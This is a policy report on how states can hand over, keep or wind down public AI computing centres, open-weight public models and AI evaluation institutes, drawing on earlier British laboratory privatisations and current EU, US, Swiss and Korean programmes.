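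The loss of expertise is the hardest harm to reverse. Helen Kenny, a former official of the Prospect union at the FSS, told MPs that more than half of its forensic scientists had left the profession altogether, according to Prospect's *Forensic science under MPs' microscope*. Both she and the union had an interest in the subject. Research suffered as well. *Written evidence submitted by Lisa Webb-Salter (FSS023)* described methods and standards that now varied between providers, and equipment and staff that were duplicated.

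Gill Tully, a former FSS scientist, was more cautious. She told the MPs that some cases would always have ended without a conviction. She said "continuing cuts and instability" made this more likely, but that the closure was not the only cause (Research Professional News' *Conviction for serious crimes less likely following FSS closure* (2013)).

The ministers' defenders fairly point out that the police were already taking their work away from the FSS, and a company that loses its main customers can't survive without a subsidy. But the police both bought forensic services and ran laboratories that competed for the work, and ministers closed the largest supplier without fixing that conflict. The private firms meant to replace the FSS then faced the same loss of business. The committee's chair, Andrew Miller, asked the government to curb police in-sourcing and stabilise the market, according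 to Channel 4 News' *Forensics closure a significant risk, say MPs*.

### What the better outcomes had in common

The Government Chemist and NPL did best, and in both cases the state kept paying for a defined job. State money wasn't enough on its own. BRE had government contracts too, but it was advising the government on products whose makers were its customers, under a contract that discouraged it from drawing conclusions. The Government Chemist's fee from the parties is too small to influence the result, and the law gives each side a reason to challenge the result.

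The state also kept the ability to resume running NPL, because it owned the laboratory, the operating contract had an end date, and a single company employed the staff. It kept no comparable option with BRE, and is now planning to build new public testing capacity nearly thirty years after the sale. The scientists who left the FSS can't return as a group.

The nature of the work may explain what happened to testing as much as the exit design does. Chemists largely agree on how to measure the water in milk, and another laboratory can catch a wrong answer by repeating the analysis, whereas a wrong answer about cladding may come to light only when a building burns. Evaluating AI systems seems closer to testing cladding, because the methods are unsettled and failures are rare but serious.

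## Which exit or retention design suits public AI computing?

Britain could take back the National Physical Laboratory because the operating contract had an end date. The EU also set end dates in law for Europe's public AI computers before it bought most of them. But the law deals mainly with who gets the hardware and who pays for it, and much less with who monitors users afterwards.

### Europe's rules for its supercomputers

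The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is an EU body that buys supercomputers together with national governments. A computing centre hosts each machine and runs it day to day. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) sets the basic ownership rules, which depend on the kind of machine.

| Machine | Owner | EU share of purchase cost | Earliest exit |
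| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-end | EuroHPC JU | Up to 50% | Five years after the acceptance test |
| Mid-range | EuroHPC JU and national authorities | Up to 35% | Once fully depreciated |
| Industrial | EuroHPC JU, alone or with private partners | Up to 35% | Four years after the acceptance test |

EuroHPC JU's board can transfer a high-end machine to its host, sell it to someone else or decommission it. The options for an industrial machine are the same, except that the transfer goes to the private partners. With a mid-range machine, EuroHPC JU's share passes to the host. A host or consortium that takes over a machine must repay its residual value, which is the purchase price minus depreciation.

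In 2024 the EU extended this approach to AI factories, which combine a supercomputer built for AI with support for researchers and small companies. EuroHPC JU owns the machines and the hosts operate them, under the *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 67/2024* (2024). Ownership can transfer to the host five years after the machine passes its acceptance test (AIwire, 2024).

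Each host has a separate agreement that sets out the details. EuroHPC JU's *Hosting Agreement* (2022), drafted for a mid-range machine that Greece, Cyprus, North Macedonia and Montenegro were helping to pay for, uses linear depreciation over five years, so the machine loses a fifth of its purchase price each year. If EuroHPC JU's share cost €100 million and the host took over after three years, the host would repay the residual value of €100 million × (1 − 3/5) = €40 million. After five years it would owe nothing.

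While the agreement runs, the host must keep the machine secure, prevent unauthorised use, report regularly on how much people use it and tell EuroHPC JU about incidents without delay. The article on the end of operations covers only the transfer, the repayment and later costs. The duty to protect confidential documents continues for ten years after EuroHPC JU's involvement ends, but the articles on reporting and security have no such extension, so the host could have no duty during that time to tell EuroHPC JU who is using the computer.

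Dismantling has a similar gap. One version of the clause in Law Insider's *End of the operations of the EuroHPC supercomputer Clause Samples* lists the steps, from disconnecting the cooling pipes to disassembling the disks and replacing the floor slabs, but doesn't include erasing the disks. Privacy law would cover any personal data on them, but model weights usually aren't personal data.

EuroHPC JU is due to close on 31 December 2033. Unless the EU postpones the closure, a high-end machine that passes its test after 2028 will still be under five years old when its owner closes.

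### Gigafactories and what the EU left to contracts

An AI gigafactory will have at least 75,000 advanced chips when complete, compared with the equivalent of about 24,000 at JUPITER in Germany, the most powerful AI factory. Each gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion, and the EU expects industry to pay for most of it.

Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), a consortium of companies, possibly with public partners, builds and runs the site. The consortium must be established in the EU for at least five years, and its lead member must be controlled by EU owners. The EU pays up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and national governments at least match that. In return, the EU and the governments get computing time in proportion to their funding.

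The regulation lets EuroHPC JU either buy part of the equipment and own it for at least five years, or commit to buying computing time for at least five years. If it owns equipment and then transfers it to the consortium, the EU receives computing time equal to the residual value instead of cash. This rule is better for oversight than the older one, because the public side keeps a right to use the machine after giving up ownership.

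A public governance body, with members from the European Commission and the paying countries, must approve certain decisions in advance. These include a change of ultimate ownership, moving critical assets out of the EU, a major change of purpose, and giving access to foreign entities that might raise security concerns. Most other matters are left to each site's contract, including how the EU will inspect the site, the terms for transferring ownership, and how the arrangement would be phased out.

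EuroHPC JU first planned to let bidders choose between the two ways of paying, but decided to buy computing time in the tender it published in July 2026, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*. Under this tender, the public side is an "anchor customer", a large early buyer whose commitment makes it easier for the consortium to raise money. It will pay for five years at a price agreed in advance, and it won't own any of the chips.

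There could be up to seven gigafactories, four medium and three large. The EU has committed €1 billion to the first phase, and national governments must add at least as much. The second phase could bring up to €4 billion more from the EU, again with matching money, but only if the next EU budget provides it. If governments match only the minimum, about €2 billion of a possible €10 billion is firm. Bids for the large sites were due on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for the medium ones to 4 February 2027 to give governments time to approve their contributions.

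Purchases under the AI gigafactory contracts could continue after EuroHPC JU, the body that signs them, has closed. *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a set of preliminary slides from EuroHPC JU, describes a main contract that lasts 78 months, with purchases under it allowed for up to 24 months more. A contract signed in June 2027 would expire in December 2033, when EuroHPC JU closes, and purchases could run until the end of 2035.

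The public veto may lapse while a gigafactory is still operating. Countries can vote on matters concerning its governance body only until ownership passes or the contract for computing time expires. The regulation doesn't explicitly say that the governance body then dissolves, but a body made up of paying governments has little standing once they stop paying. A gigafactory might therefore have public overseers for only its first five to eight years.

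### America's operations centre and company partnerships

America's National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot began in 2024 and has supported more than 800 projects, with over 25 companies and non-profits taking part, according to *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026). The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 but is becoming permanent, according to *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026).

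On 1 September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre for it, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award is $35 million over five years, or about $7 million a year, according to Bruch (2026). The money comes from NSF's normal appropriations, FedScoop reported. In its call for applicants, NSF said the winner might later get more responsibilities, depending on priorities, performance and funds.

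"Permanent" here means a five-year award that Congress funds from an annual budget. The centre will run the national portal and coordinate the organisations that supply computing. NSF calls it the operational backbone of NAIRR, but other organisations own most of the machines. The centre could presumably refuse an applicant, but it would have to ask a company to stop a job on that company's computer.

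NSF has ended arrangements like this before. In 1997 it held an open competition to replace its programme of university supercomputer centres. Partnerships led by the centres in Illinois and San Diego won, while the centres at Cornell and Pittsburgh lost their core funding. Pittsburgh won an award for a new machine in 2000, and San Diego now leads the NAIRR centre.

The 1997 competition shows that a state can replace an operator without selling anything, provided that several capable operators exist. The host also matters. Because the universities employed the staff and could keep a centre going on other money, losing a federal award did not necessarily break up the team. A company set up to run one computing centre would have no other income to keep its staff.

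The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, involves companies more deeply. It connects the supercomputers and scientific data of the Department of Energy's national laboratories to AI systems. By December the department had agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. The order required the department to write standard partnership terms on matters such as ownership, licensing and security, but set no end date for the mission.

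The department had announced two machines with the chipmaker AMD a month before the order. It said that it would host the computers, the companies would supply the machines and the capital, and both sides would share the computing power. This gets the laboratories new machines quickly, but the state may own the building while a company has rights over much of what happens inside it. The department could publish who may use each share of the machines and who keeps them at the end, to avoid terms as hidden as the NSF's with ANS.

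### Britain, California and China

Britain's AI Research Resource consists mainly of machines at universities, such as Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol. The government plans to expand it twentyfold by 2030. No Act of Parliament created the resource, so no statute sets an end date for it or protects it. In 2023 ministers promised priority access to the body now called the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. That promise bears more directly on safety than most of the European rules do, but a minister could drop it without a vote.

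A 2025 California law set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud for AI research, once the legislature provides the money. The consortium must report by 1 January 2027 and then dissolve, but California has set no end date for CalCompute itself. A plan for running CalCompute would be the natural place to say what happens when its first chips wear out, and including this would take almost no extra work.

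China is linking data centres across the country into a national computing network with eight regional hubs. State-owned telecom companies build and run much of it. The government's 2023 plan set targets for construction and use by the end of 2025, and there is no sign that the state intends to withdraw.

### What a computing operator can do for safety

A public centre can do the four jobs that Heim and colleagues proposed for cloud companies and also set aside time for safety research.

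- Checking users. Gigafactories must screen users across the whole site, even where a large cloud company resells part of the capacity. But the screening mainly concerns foreign ownership and security. A university in an EU country could pass it easily with a reckless project.
- Keeping usage records. A job log has the user, the number of chips and the hours. European hosts must already submit yearly data on the use of computing time. That is enough to divide up the bill, but a tester who wants to find one unusual training run needs records of individual jobs, and needs them within days.
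- Securing model weights. Someone has to control physical access to the storage and the administrator accounts, and wipe the disks at the end.
- Reserving time for safety research. Outside testers need chips to run and probe models, often at short notice and sometimes in large blocks.
- Cutting off access. The operator needs a rule on who may order this, and protection from lawsuits if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

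Some of these functions conflict with users' interests. A company won't train a valuable model at a centre where officials can read its files. The gigafactory tender addresses this risk for foreign officials by requiring that logs and other operational data stay in the EU, out of reach of other countries' laws, but European officials could misuse the same logs. A reasonable compromise is to let the overseer see job records at any time, but the contents of a job only with a stated reason.

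### Five designs compared

The table compares five ways of organising public computing after the first generation of machines, using the five functions. The entries are judgements based on the rules above, and a good contract could improve several of them.

| Design | Checking users | Usage records | Securing weights | Time for safety research | Cutting off access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
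| Transfer to the host | Host | Host; public reports may stop | Host | Only if the transfer terms reserve it | Host |
| Contractor operation | Contractor, under state rules | State can inspect | Contractor, to a state standard | State reserves it | State can order it |
| Private consortium with public time | Consortium; officials monitor | Consortium and its large customers | Consortium | From the public share | Consortium |
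| Closure and purchase of time | State, for users it funds | Provider | Provider | State buys it | State, for users it funds |
| Permanent public operation | State | State | State | State reserves it | State |

**Transfer to the host** changes little at first, because the same staff keep running the same computer. European hosts are mostly public research centres, so the machine usually stays in public hands. While EuroHPC JU owns a machine, it sets the rules for its share of the computing time, and the EU can demand direct access in an emergency or for security reasons. These outside checks apply to EuroHPC machines, so they presumably end with the transfer.

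After five years the EU gives away a working computer for nothing, so it could ask for continued logging and a few hours a week for testers in return. If the transfer comes early, it could apply the gigafactory rule and take the residual value in computing time. At a hypothetical price of €2 per chip per hour, the €40 million in the earlier example would buy 20 million chip-hours, enough to run about 2,300 chips for a year. That would be a large resource for any safety team outside the biggest companies.

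**Contractor operation** leaves the state with the residual control right, in Hart's sense, so it can order the contractor to stop a job even if the contract doesn't mention it. The contractor can also pay staff more than civil service rates. But the state needs officials who understand the system. If none of them can read a job log, the contractor decides what counts as suspicious. Good engineers may also leave before each competition if the contract is rebid often.

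**A private consortium with public access time** raises the most money and gives officials a veto over new owners. Unlike the holder of BT's special share, the governance body also monitors the kinds of users on the site and how the operator screens them. If it finds the screening too weak, however, the tender provides only that it "may suggest additional measures". Large cloud companies that rent part of the site keep operational control of their share and may not be covered by the rules on where data must stay. A consortium that has to recover billions of euros also has little reason to turn away a big customer.

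The tender gives public users priority for very large jobs only "on a best-efforts basis". A tester who needs thousands of chips at once to examine a model before its release would therefore have no guarantee of getting them. But the regulation lets EuroHPC JU's board write special access rules for security-related projects, so the board could reserve some of the EU's share of computing time for safety research without a new law.

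**Closure and purchase of computing time** is the easiest design to leave, because the state rents the newest chips and can stop when it likes. Its influence lasts only as long as its grants and reaches only the people who receive them, as with the NSF after it closed NSFNET. Purchased time can still support safety research well, and a small country may need nothing more.

**Permanent public operation** does best in the table, but the table assumes that the state does its job. A ministry that runs the centre would be checking itself, and if money gets tight it will probably cut safety staff before computing time, because users notice missing computing time at once. The Bank of England runs CHAPS well, but it recovers its costs from banks that have no alternative. Universities don't cover costs in this way, and commercial users can go elsewhere.

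All five designs are limited because a developer who dislikes the checks at a public centre can rent chips from a private company. Even perfect oversight of public computing would therefore miss most dangerous work, which general laws on AI developers and cloud providers have to cover. A public centre can still provide computing time for independent testers, and the state gains employees with first-hand experience of large training runs. The centre can also avoid being the easiest place to do something reckless. These benefits are worthwhile, but they don't justify building a centre that nobody needs for research.

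### The risk of owning obsolete chips

An obvious financial objection to public ownership is that chips go out of date too fast. The gigafactory tender measures capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 and was in high demand the following year. The tender now instructs bidders to use the H100 only as a unit of measurement and to install newer chips. A government that spent its whole budget on H100s would soon have outdated hardware and would still have to pay for the electricity to run it.

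How bad this is depends on how fast computing gets cheaper. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of a given amount of computing halves every two years, and that an old machine is worth only what the same computing would cost new. The table compares that value with the value under the EU's linear depreciation, for a share that cost €100 million.

| Years after purchase | Value under linear depreciation (€ million) | Value if costs halve every two years (€ million) |
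| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | 71 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 40 | 35 |
| 4 | 20 | 25 |
| 5 | 0 | 18 |

On these numbers, a host that took over in the first three years would overpay, while one that waited until the fifth year would get a machine worth €18 million for free. Hosts therefore have a strong incentive to wait, and the public owner bears nearly all the loss of value. The estimate ignores electricity and repair costs, which would make the old machine worth less.

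Demand can also fall short. In 2025 there were reports that many of China's new AI data centres were largely idle after local governments and companies had rushed to build them. A ministry that has publicly celebrated the opening of a centre will find it hard to admit that the centre is underused.

Buying computing time avoids less of the risk of ageing chips than it seems to. The EU will pay its gigafactories a pre-agreed price for five years. If costs halve every two years, the same computing will sell for a quarter of that price by the start of the fifth year, but the EU will still pay the original price. Second-phase prices for the same performance cannot exceed first-phase prices, but those will have been set years earlier. Bidders who expect costs to fall may offer a lower price from the start, but the public would still pay for the chips' ageing, spread evenly over the contract. Buying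 time does protect the state from construction delays, because payments start only when the site works, and from being left with the building.

Chips are only part of a computing centre. The site, power connection, cooling and trained staff last through several generations of hardware, and in many places a large power connection takes longer to get than the chips. A state can keep those and treat the chips as consumables. Old chips also remain somewhat useful for oversight. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so a machine too slow to train a leading model may still be good enough for testing smaller ones.

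This reply doesn't justify every project. If researchers don't want the computing, a public site is a loss, whatever oversight it allows. The British and American programmes have an advantage here because they grew out of university centres that already had users.

### Which design to choose

For a state with enough demand to fill a centre, the best choice is probably a publicly owned site run by a university or company, with each contract lasting about as long as one generation of chips. The state would own the land, the building, the power connection and the usage records, and it would write the access rules. About every five years, it would sell the old chips or pass them to a university, then decide whether to buy new ones, change the operator or close the centre. It could buy commercial computing time for peaks in demand, under the same access rules.

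This choice is inferred from other fields. NPL is the closest precedent, but the state understood that laboratory's job well, and it won't always understand AI computing as well. Unlike permanent public operation, the design also forces a regular decision on whether the centre is still worth the money, and it gives the operator a reason to behave well before the next competition. Because the state keeps the site, a bad decision on one contract doesn't bind it for the next.

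Whether an exit or retention design suits public AI computing depends on four conditions. The safety staff need a budget separate from the centre's operating money, or the operator will save money at their expense. They should work for a body other than the ministry that owns the site. That body must be able to see the systems and order changes to them, powers that CHAPS Co lacked. At least one public employee has to know enough to challenge the contractor's engineers.

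A government that can't meet these conditions should choose a simpler design. A small country could buy computing time with safety conditions attached, as EU members without a gigafactory will be able to do from gigafactories abroad. Transfer to a public host is good enough for a machine that mostly serves academic research, as long as the transfer includes the logging duties and some testing time. A country whose officials are likely to misuse the records or award the contract to friends would do better to leave the machines with independent universities and give the state fewer powers over them.

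Europe has already chosen private consortia for its largest sites, mainly because it couldn't afford to build them itself. It can still improve the terms, for example by letting the public governance body keep its powers for as long as a site operates above a certain size, even if the EU stops buying computing time there. Changing the first contracts would be awkward now that bids for the large sites are in. But EuroHPC JU will sign separate contracts for the second phase, which carries about 80% of the possible public money, and the consortia will want that money enough to accept stricter terms.

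## What can a state still control after it hands over or releases a public AI model?

Europe can still tighten the terms for its gigafactories, because the machines will stay where the consortia put them. A state has much less control over a published model, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can run, change and share it.

### Who maintains the public models of late 2026

Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, develop the AI model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). Version 1.5 came out on 24 July 2026 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone modify, redistribute and sell it.

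The team plans regular updates over the coming years, according to CSCS (2026). Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, told the Swiss IT company ti&m that the team was aiming for two versions a year. The schedule has already slipped. In May, another leader expected version 2.0 later this year (Schlag, 2026, *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*), but the official roadmap now gives 2027. A grant of CHF 20 million covers 2025 to 2028, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. The promises all concern new versions, and none commits the team to fixing old ones until a given date.

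OpenEuroLLM, a €37.4 million project of 20 European research institutions, companies and computing centres, is set to end even more abruptly. It finishes on 31 January 2028, according to AI Sweden, one of the partners. OpenEuroLLM's *Deliverables* schedule lists the final models as due that same day and includes no upkeep afterwards. By March 2026 the project had released small reference models and was planning one with 8 billion parameters, according to OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026).

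Other European groups have already published larger models. EuroLLM-22B, whose team includes researchers in Lisbon and Paris, has 22 billion parameters and an Apache licence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model for 34 European languages.

The European Commission has two models of its own. Slator, a language-industry publication, reported that the Commission's translation department released one in July, adapted from an open model by the French company Mistral. Only legal entities based in the EU can download it from the Commission, but its Apache licence lets them pass it on, so the restriction will probably hold only for the first download.

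The Commission also chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters (European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026)). Domyn says the consortium gets up to 2.5% of Europe's public supercomputing capacity for one year, and it expects to launch the model within a year. The public support could therefore run out at about the time people start using the model.

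South Korea pays companies to build models. Its competition began in June 2025 with the aim of reaching 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, and three teams remain, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. Their computing for the current six months would cost about 120 billion won (roughly $90 million) to rent, officials told the Korean outlet iNews24 (Ahn, 2026). The government plans to pick two finalists in February 2027. In August it dropped a fourth team, Motif Technologies, whose model had the highest score on one global index of any from outside the US and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). A company that loses its funding presumably keeps its model and decides alone how long to maintain it.

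### Why the release matters more than a later sale

The NSF could close its internet backbone because the traffic ran through machines that it paid for, and Britain could create a special share in the Green Investment Bank because the bank was a single company. Apertus, by contrast, has been downloaded more than four million times. Downloads don't show how many people use the model, but Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that the project's community lead knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 altered versions. Jaggi admits that the team can't fully track how people use it.

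Most altered versions of a released model are probably harmless or useful. AI Singapore, for instance, adapted Apertus to several South-East Asian languages. But anyone with the weights can retrain a model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the original developers would have no way to notice.

If the Swiss universities sold their rights in Apertus, the buyer could close the official download page, keep later versions secret and charge for them. It could not withdraw existing copies, because the Apache licence is irrevocable. Meta's licence for its Llama models is explicitly revocable, as Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, but revoking it would stop only the users who obey licences.

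Extra rules attached to the download are just as easy to lose. The Apertus developers added a use policy to the licence. In *Apertus*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one participant noted that if someone accepts the policy and then republishes the model under the Apache licence alone, the next person never has to agree to the policy.

A state worried about safety therefore has to do most of its safety work before it publishes the weights. Its later choice of owner matters for the people, the servers and the next version.

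A published model also ages, although its file never changes. Attackers learn new ways to trick it, people ask the developers to remove their personal data from it, and better models appear. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds on Apertus, estimates that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it launched.

### What a state can still keep or transfer

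| What remains | What the holder can do with it | Oversight function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hosted service | Watch how people use it, block a user, replace a faulty version | Seeing, intervening |
| The name | Refuse it to unsafe altered versions | Intervening, weakly |
| Training records | Trace a fault to the data or step that caused it | Testing |
| Unreleased versions | Examine them before outsiders can copy them, and hold them back | Testing, intervening |
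| Test results | Compare versions and tell users about weaknesses | Testing |
| The duty to warn and patch | Alert users and offer a fix | Intervening |
| The right to train successors | Set the safety terms of the next model | Intervening |

None of these pays for the staff. A hosted service can earn money, but someone also has to buy the computing for it.

The hosted service gives the best view of users, but only of those who choose it. Someone planning a cyberattack would download the weights to avoid the logs. Much of the hosting of Apertus is also done outside the Swiss government. The non-profit behind the Public AI Inference Utility calls itself the "official international deployer" in Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). Its free chat service runs on donated computing, with no guarantee of availability. Another organisation, Current AI, has built a chatbot on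 Apertus, and EPFL doesn't run it or manage its user data (Petersen, in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*). CSCS started its own service for Swiss academics in July.

Even an open project can't publish all its training records. The Apertus team filtered personal information out of its data, and a list of what it removed would expose the people concerned. A tester might still need that list to find out why the filter missed something. Public records also need upkeep. *Apertus v1.5*, by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, gave the official summary of the version 1.5 training data grades of C and C+.

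The duty to patch is the hardest to carry out, because nobody can push a fix to a copy on someone else's computer. As a partial solution, the Apertus developers said they would collect requests to delete personal data and publish a filter file, which users would apply to the model's output every six months. However, a copy of their model card at the hosting company FriendliAI reads "Currently no output filter is provided", with a request that users check back. Even a finished filter would work only for users who downloaded it.

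An Apache licence gives everyone the legal right to train a successor, but other people lack the team and the computing power. Training the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus took 4,096 GPUs for three months, or almost 9 million GPU-hours, which would cost about €18 million at the €2 per GPU-hour assumed for Europe's machines. The state can keep control over the next version by paying for its training and attaching conditions to the money.

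### The safety case for and against publishing weights

Publishing a model's weights helps outside researchers test it. Tan and colleagues explain that when a company lets researchers test a model only through its own servers, they often can't verify which version they are testing, and the company can withdraw access. Someone who holds the weights can repeat the same test in five years. Open weights also protect some users' data. The canton of Ticino runs its own copy of Apertus to translate documents, many of them sensitive, so that they never leave the canton's control.

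A state that publishes a model can no longer monitor its use, cut off a user or fix a fault in every copy. Tan and colleagues strongly support openness, but they write that open models are often less safe than closed ones, because many are research products and nobody funds continuing safety work on them. They add that developers make some of the decisive safety choices when they select the training data, long before release. The developers of EuroLLM warn on the page for one of their 9-billion-parameter models that they haven't trained it to follow human preferences and that it may produce harmful content (Hugging Face's *EuroLLM 9B 2512*). People who get the model file elsewhere may not see this warning.

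I'd give most weight to how much a release adds to what people can already download. The largest version of the original Apertus is well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning, so a criminal would have little reason to choose it, and publishing it was probably safe.

This reasoning gets weaker as governments aim for more capable models. The Commission wants to publish EUROPA's model and wants it to be among the most capable in the world. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that South Korea's science minister justified a new 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) programme partly by the need to respond to cybersecurity threats. A model that is good at finding security holes for defenders will also find them for attackers. If every developer compares its release only with the previous one, each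 increase in danger looks small even as the total keeps growing.

### Should a state maintain a model that has fallen behind?

Tan and colleagues argue for public hosting and upkeep because weights alone are useless to most people, who also need servers, adaptation and software. They add that companies can stop providing these whenever they like. Their examples include reports that Llama 4 will be the last of Meta's open family, and Alibaba's withdrawal of the free version of its coding tool in April 2026. Tan has ties to the group behind the hosting service for Apertus, so he isn't neutral, but the examples don't depend on his view.

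Some defenders of public AI take seriously the objection that it will be inefficient and easy for interest groups to capture. They reply that governments produced GPS, the early internet and the Hubble telescope, and that bodies such as the physics laboratory CERN show how to resist capture. GPS seems to me the most relevant example, since its value depends on a government paying for it every year. But GPS had no rival that doubled in quality within a single budget cycle, as a public AI model might.

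South Koreans disagree about that problem. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, argues that companies and public bodies will use a stronger Korean model once it exists, so there may be no need to continue the older project "just to comply with the policy". Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon replies that industry also needs cheaper, faster and more specialised models (Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The government is keeping both programmes. It will fund the new one through equity investment, which companies must match, and turn the older one towards industrial uses (Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

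Both sides have a point, because competing with the best models takes billions, while supporting a model that people already use takes a small team. Ticino's translation tool runs on the smaller Apertus model. After adaptation, the model scored 94% in the tool supplier's tests, compared with 91.4% for a Llama model that the supplier seems not to have adapted. An office like that doesn't need the best model, but it does need someone to tell it about a serious fault. However, the Zurich agency Liip has not yet used Apertus in client projects because it didn't think the model was ready. A state could sensibly stop training rivals to the leading models and still support an old model for a fixed period, extending that support only if enough people are using the model.

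### Three designs

Under "release and stop", the state publishes the weights, the grant ends and the researchers move on. This is what happens when nobody plans anything else, and OpenEuroLLM is currently heading for it. The approach costs nothing and is fine for small research models. But if public offices rely on the model, nobody is left to repeat the tests or read reports of misuse.

The state could instead transfer the model to a foundation with money for maintenance. If five staff cost €150,000 a year each and their computing cost €250,000 a year in total, five years of support would cost €5 million, about 13% of OpenEuroLLM's budget. These staffing figures are invented, but the order of magnitude seems right. The state should pay the full sum upfront, much as Sallie Mae's trust held the money for its last bonds, because Public AI's reliance on donated computing shows how fragile the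 alternative is. The foundation also needs rights over successor models and access to the private training records. Otherwise it could end up like the Green Purposes Company, protecting something its owner no longer used. Even a well-funded foundation could only issue warnings and patches, because it would have no power over copies of the model.

A state keeps the most control if it hosts the model itself and releases it in stages. Public offices would first use the model through the state's own servers. Vetted testers would then get the weights, and the state would publish them only if the testers found nothing alarming. The Commission already does some of this by running its translation department's model inside a Commission summarising service. South Korea plans a free AI service for all residents by the end of 2026, according to Yoon (2026) of the Korean news site Wikitree, but offering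 a service doesn't commit it to staged release.

Staged release has drawbacks. The state has to keep buying GPUs, and a thief who copies the weights has in effect published them. Schlag, who argues for national models, observes that whoever serves a model sees every query. That includes the user's own government, which would be a good reason to prefer published weights in a country with weak courts.

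For a model that is clearly weaker than others already in circulation, the foundation is probably the best choice. Staged release is worthwhile for a model that would be among the strongest anyone could download. The choice should depend on what the model can do, not its number of parameters, because small models keep improving.

### What an end-of-support notice should contain

Under all three designs, maintenance of any given version eventually ends. Inmarsat must give three years' notice before it changes part of its distress service, which is too long for software that ages this fast. A year's notice would probably give a public office time to switch. None of the cases above has a standard form for such a notice, so the contents below are a suggestion.

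- The exact versions affected, and the last day on which anyone will fix faults in them.
- The day the hosted service closes.
- Known faults and dangerous abilities, with the date of the last tests and a list of what nobody tested. Details that would help an attacker should go only to a public testing body.
- The final filter for personal data, and the name of whoever will handle later deletion requests.
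- An address for reports of serious misuse, and the body that will read them.
- A suggested replacement, with its results on the same tests.
- Where the unpublished training records are, and who may see them.
- A plain reminder that existing copies will keep working and that the licence still applies.

Posting the notice on the download page isn't enough, because many users never return to it. The developers should write to the deployments they know about and ask the makers of altered versions to pass the notice on. Apertus 1.5 already makes people log in and accept conditions before downloading, a step that a third party copied in Hugging Face's *Apertus 1.5 8B*. Developers could use this step to build a mailing list if they tell users about it at the time.

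The developers should also set the end date when they release the model, while they still have staff and money. This is particularly important for OpenEuroLLM, because if it publishes its final models on the last day of the project, the consortium will have no time to write a notice. One of the 20 partners would then have to agree before that day to keep answering the mail.

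## Who should run AI evaluation facilities in the long run?

When a public model loses support, a testing body outside the project should receive the list of its dangerous faults. That body needs competent staff and a good chance of still existing next year. Britain has one that probably qualifies. The American one has had a difficult year, and Europe's public testing facilities mostly do a different job.

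### The public evaluators in late 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the science ministry, according to the institute's note beneath de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Ministers can generally change such a unit's remit without a vote in Parliament, as they did in February 2025 when they dropped bias from AISI's remit and changed its name from the AI Safety Institute. AISI has relied on agreements with companies for access to unreleased models. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release.

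The institute also has close ties to ministers. In September 2026 the government made Jade Leung both its vice-chair and the security adviser to the government's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Testers with a colleague in that position can get a warning to the right people within hours, but they may also find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses the government.

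The American body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is much smaller. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

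In April CAISI's director lost the job within days of getting it, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its test reports, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings will be softened to suit the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money, which is a fair point given its budget of $10 million a year.

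No law specifically establishes CAISSI. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put it into law and authorise its funding. Its access to models began with voluntary promises that companies made under President Biden. In September President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a new voluntary pact, and his administration hasn't said how it will check that they comply.

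Europe's testing and experimentation facilities let companies try out AI products in healthcare, farming, manufacturing and city services. The EU and national governments gave them more than €220 million for five years from January 2023, so the grants run out around the end of 2027, and the facilities are supposed to attract paying customers by then. Customer fees may work for testing farm robots, but they would be a poor way to fund dangerous-capability tests, because the developer is the only obvious customer.

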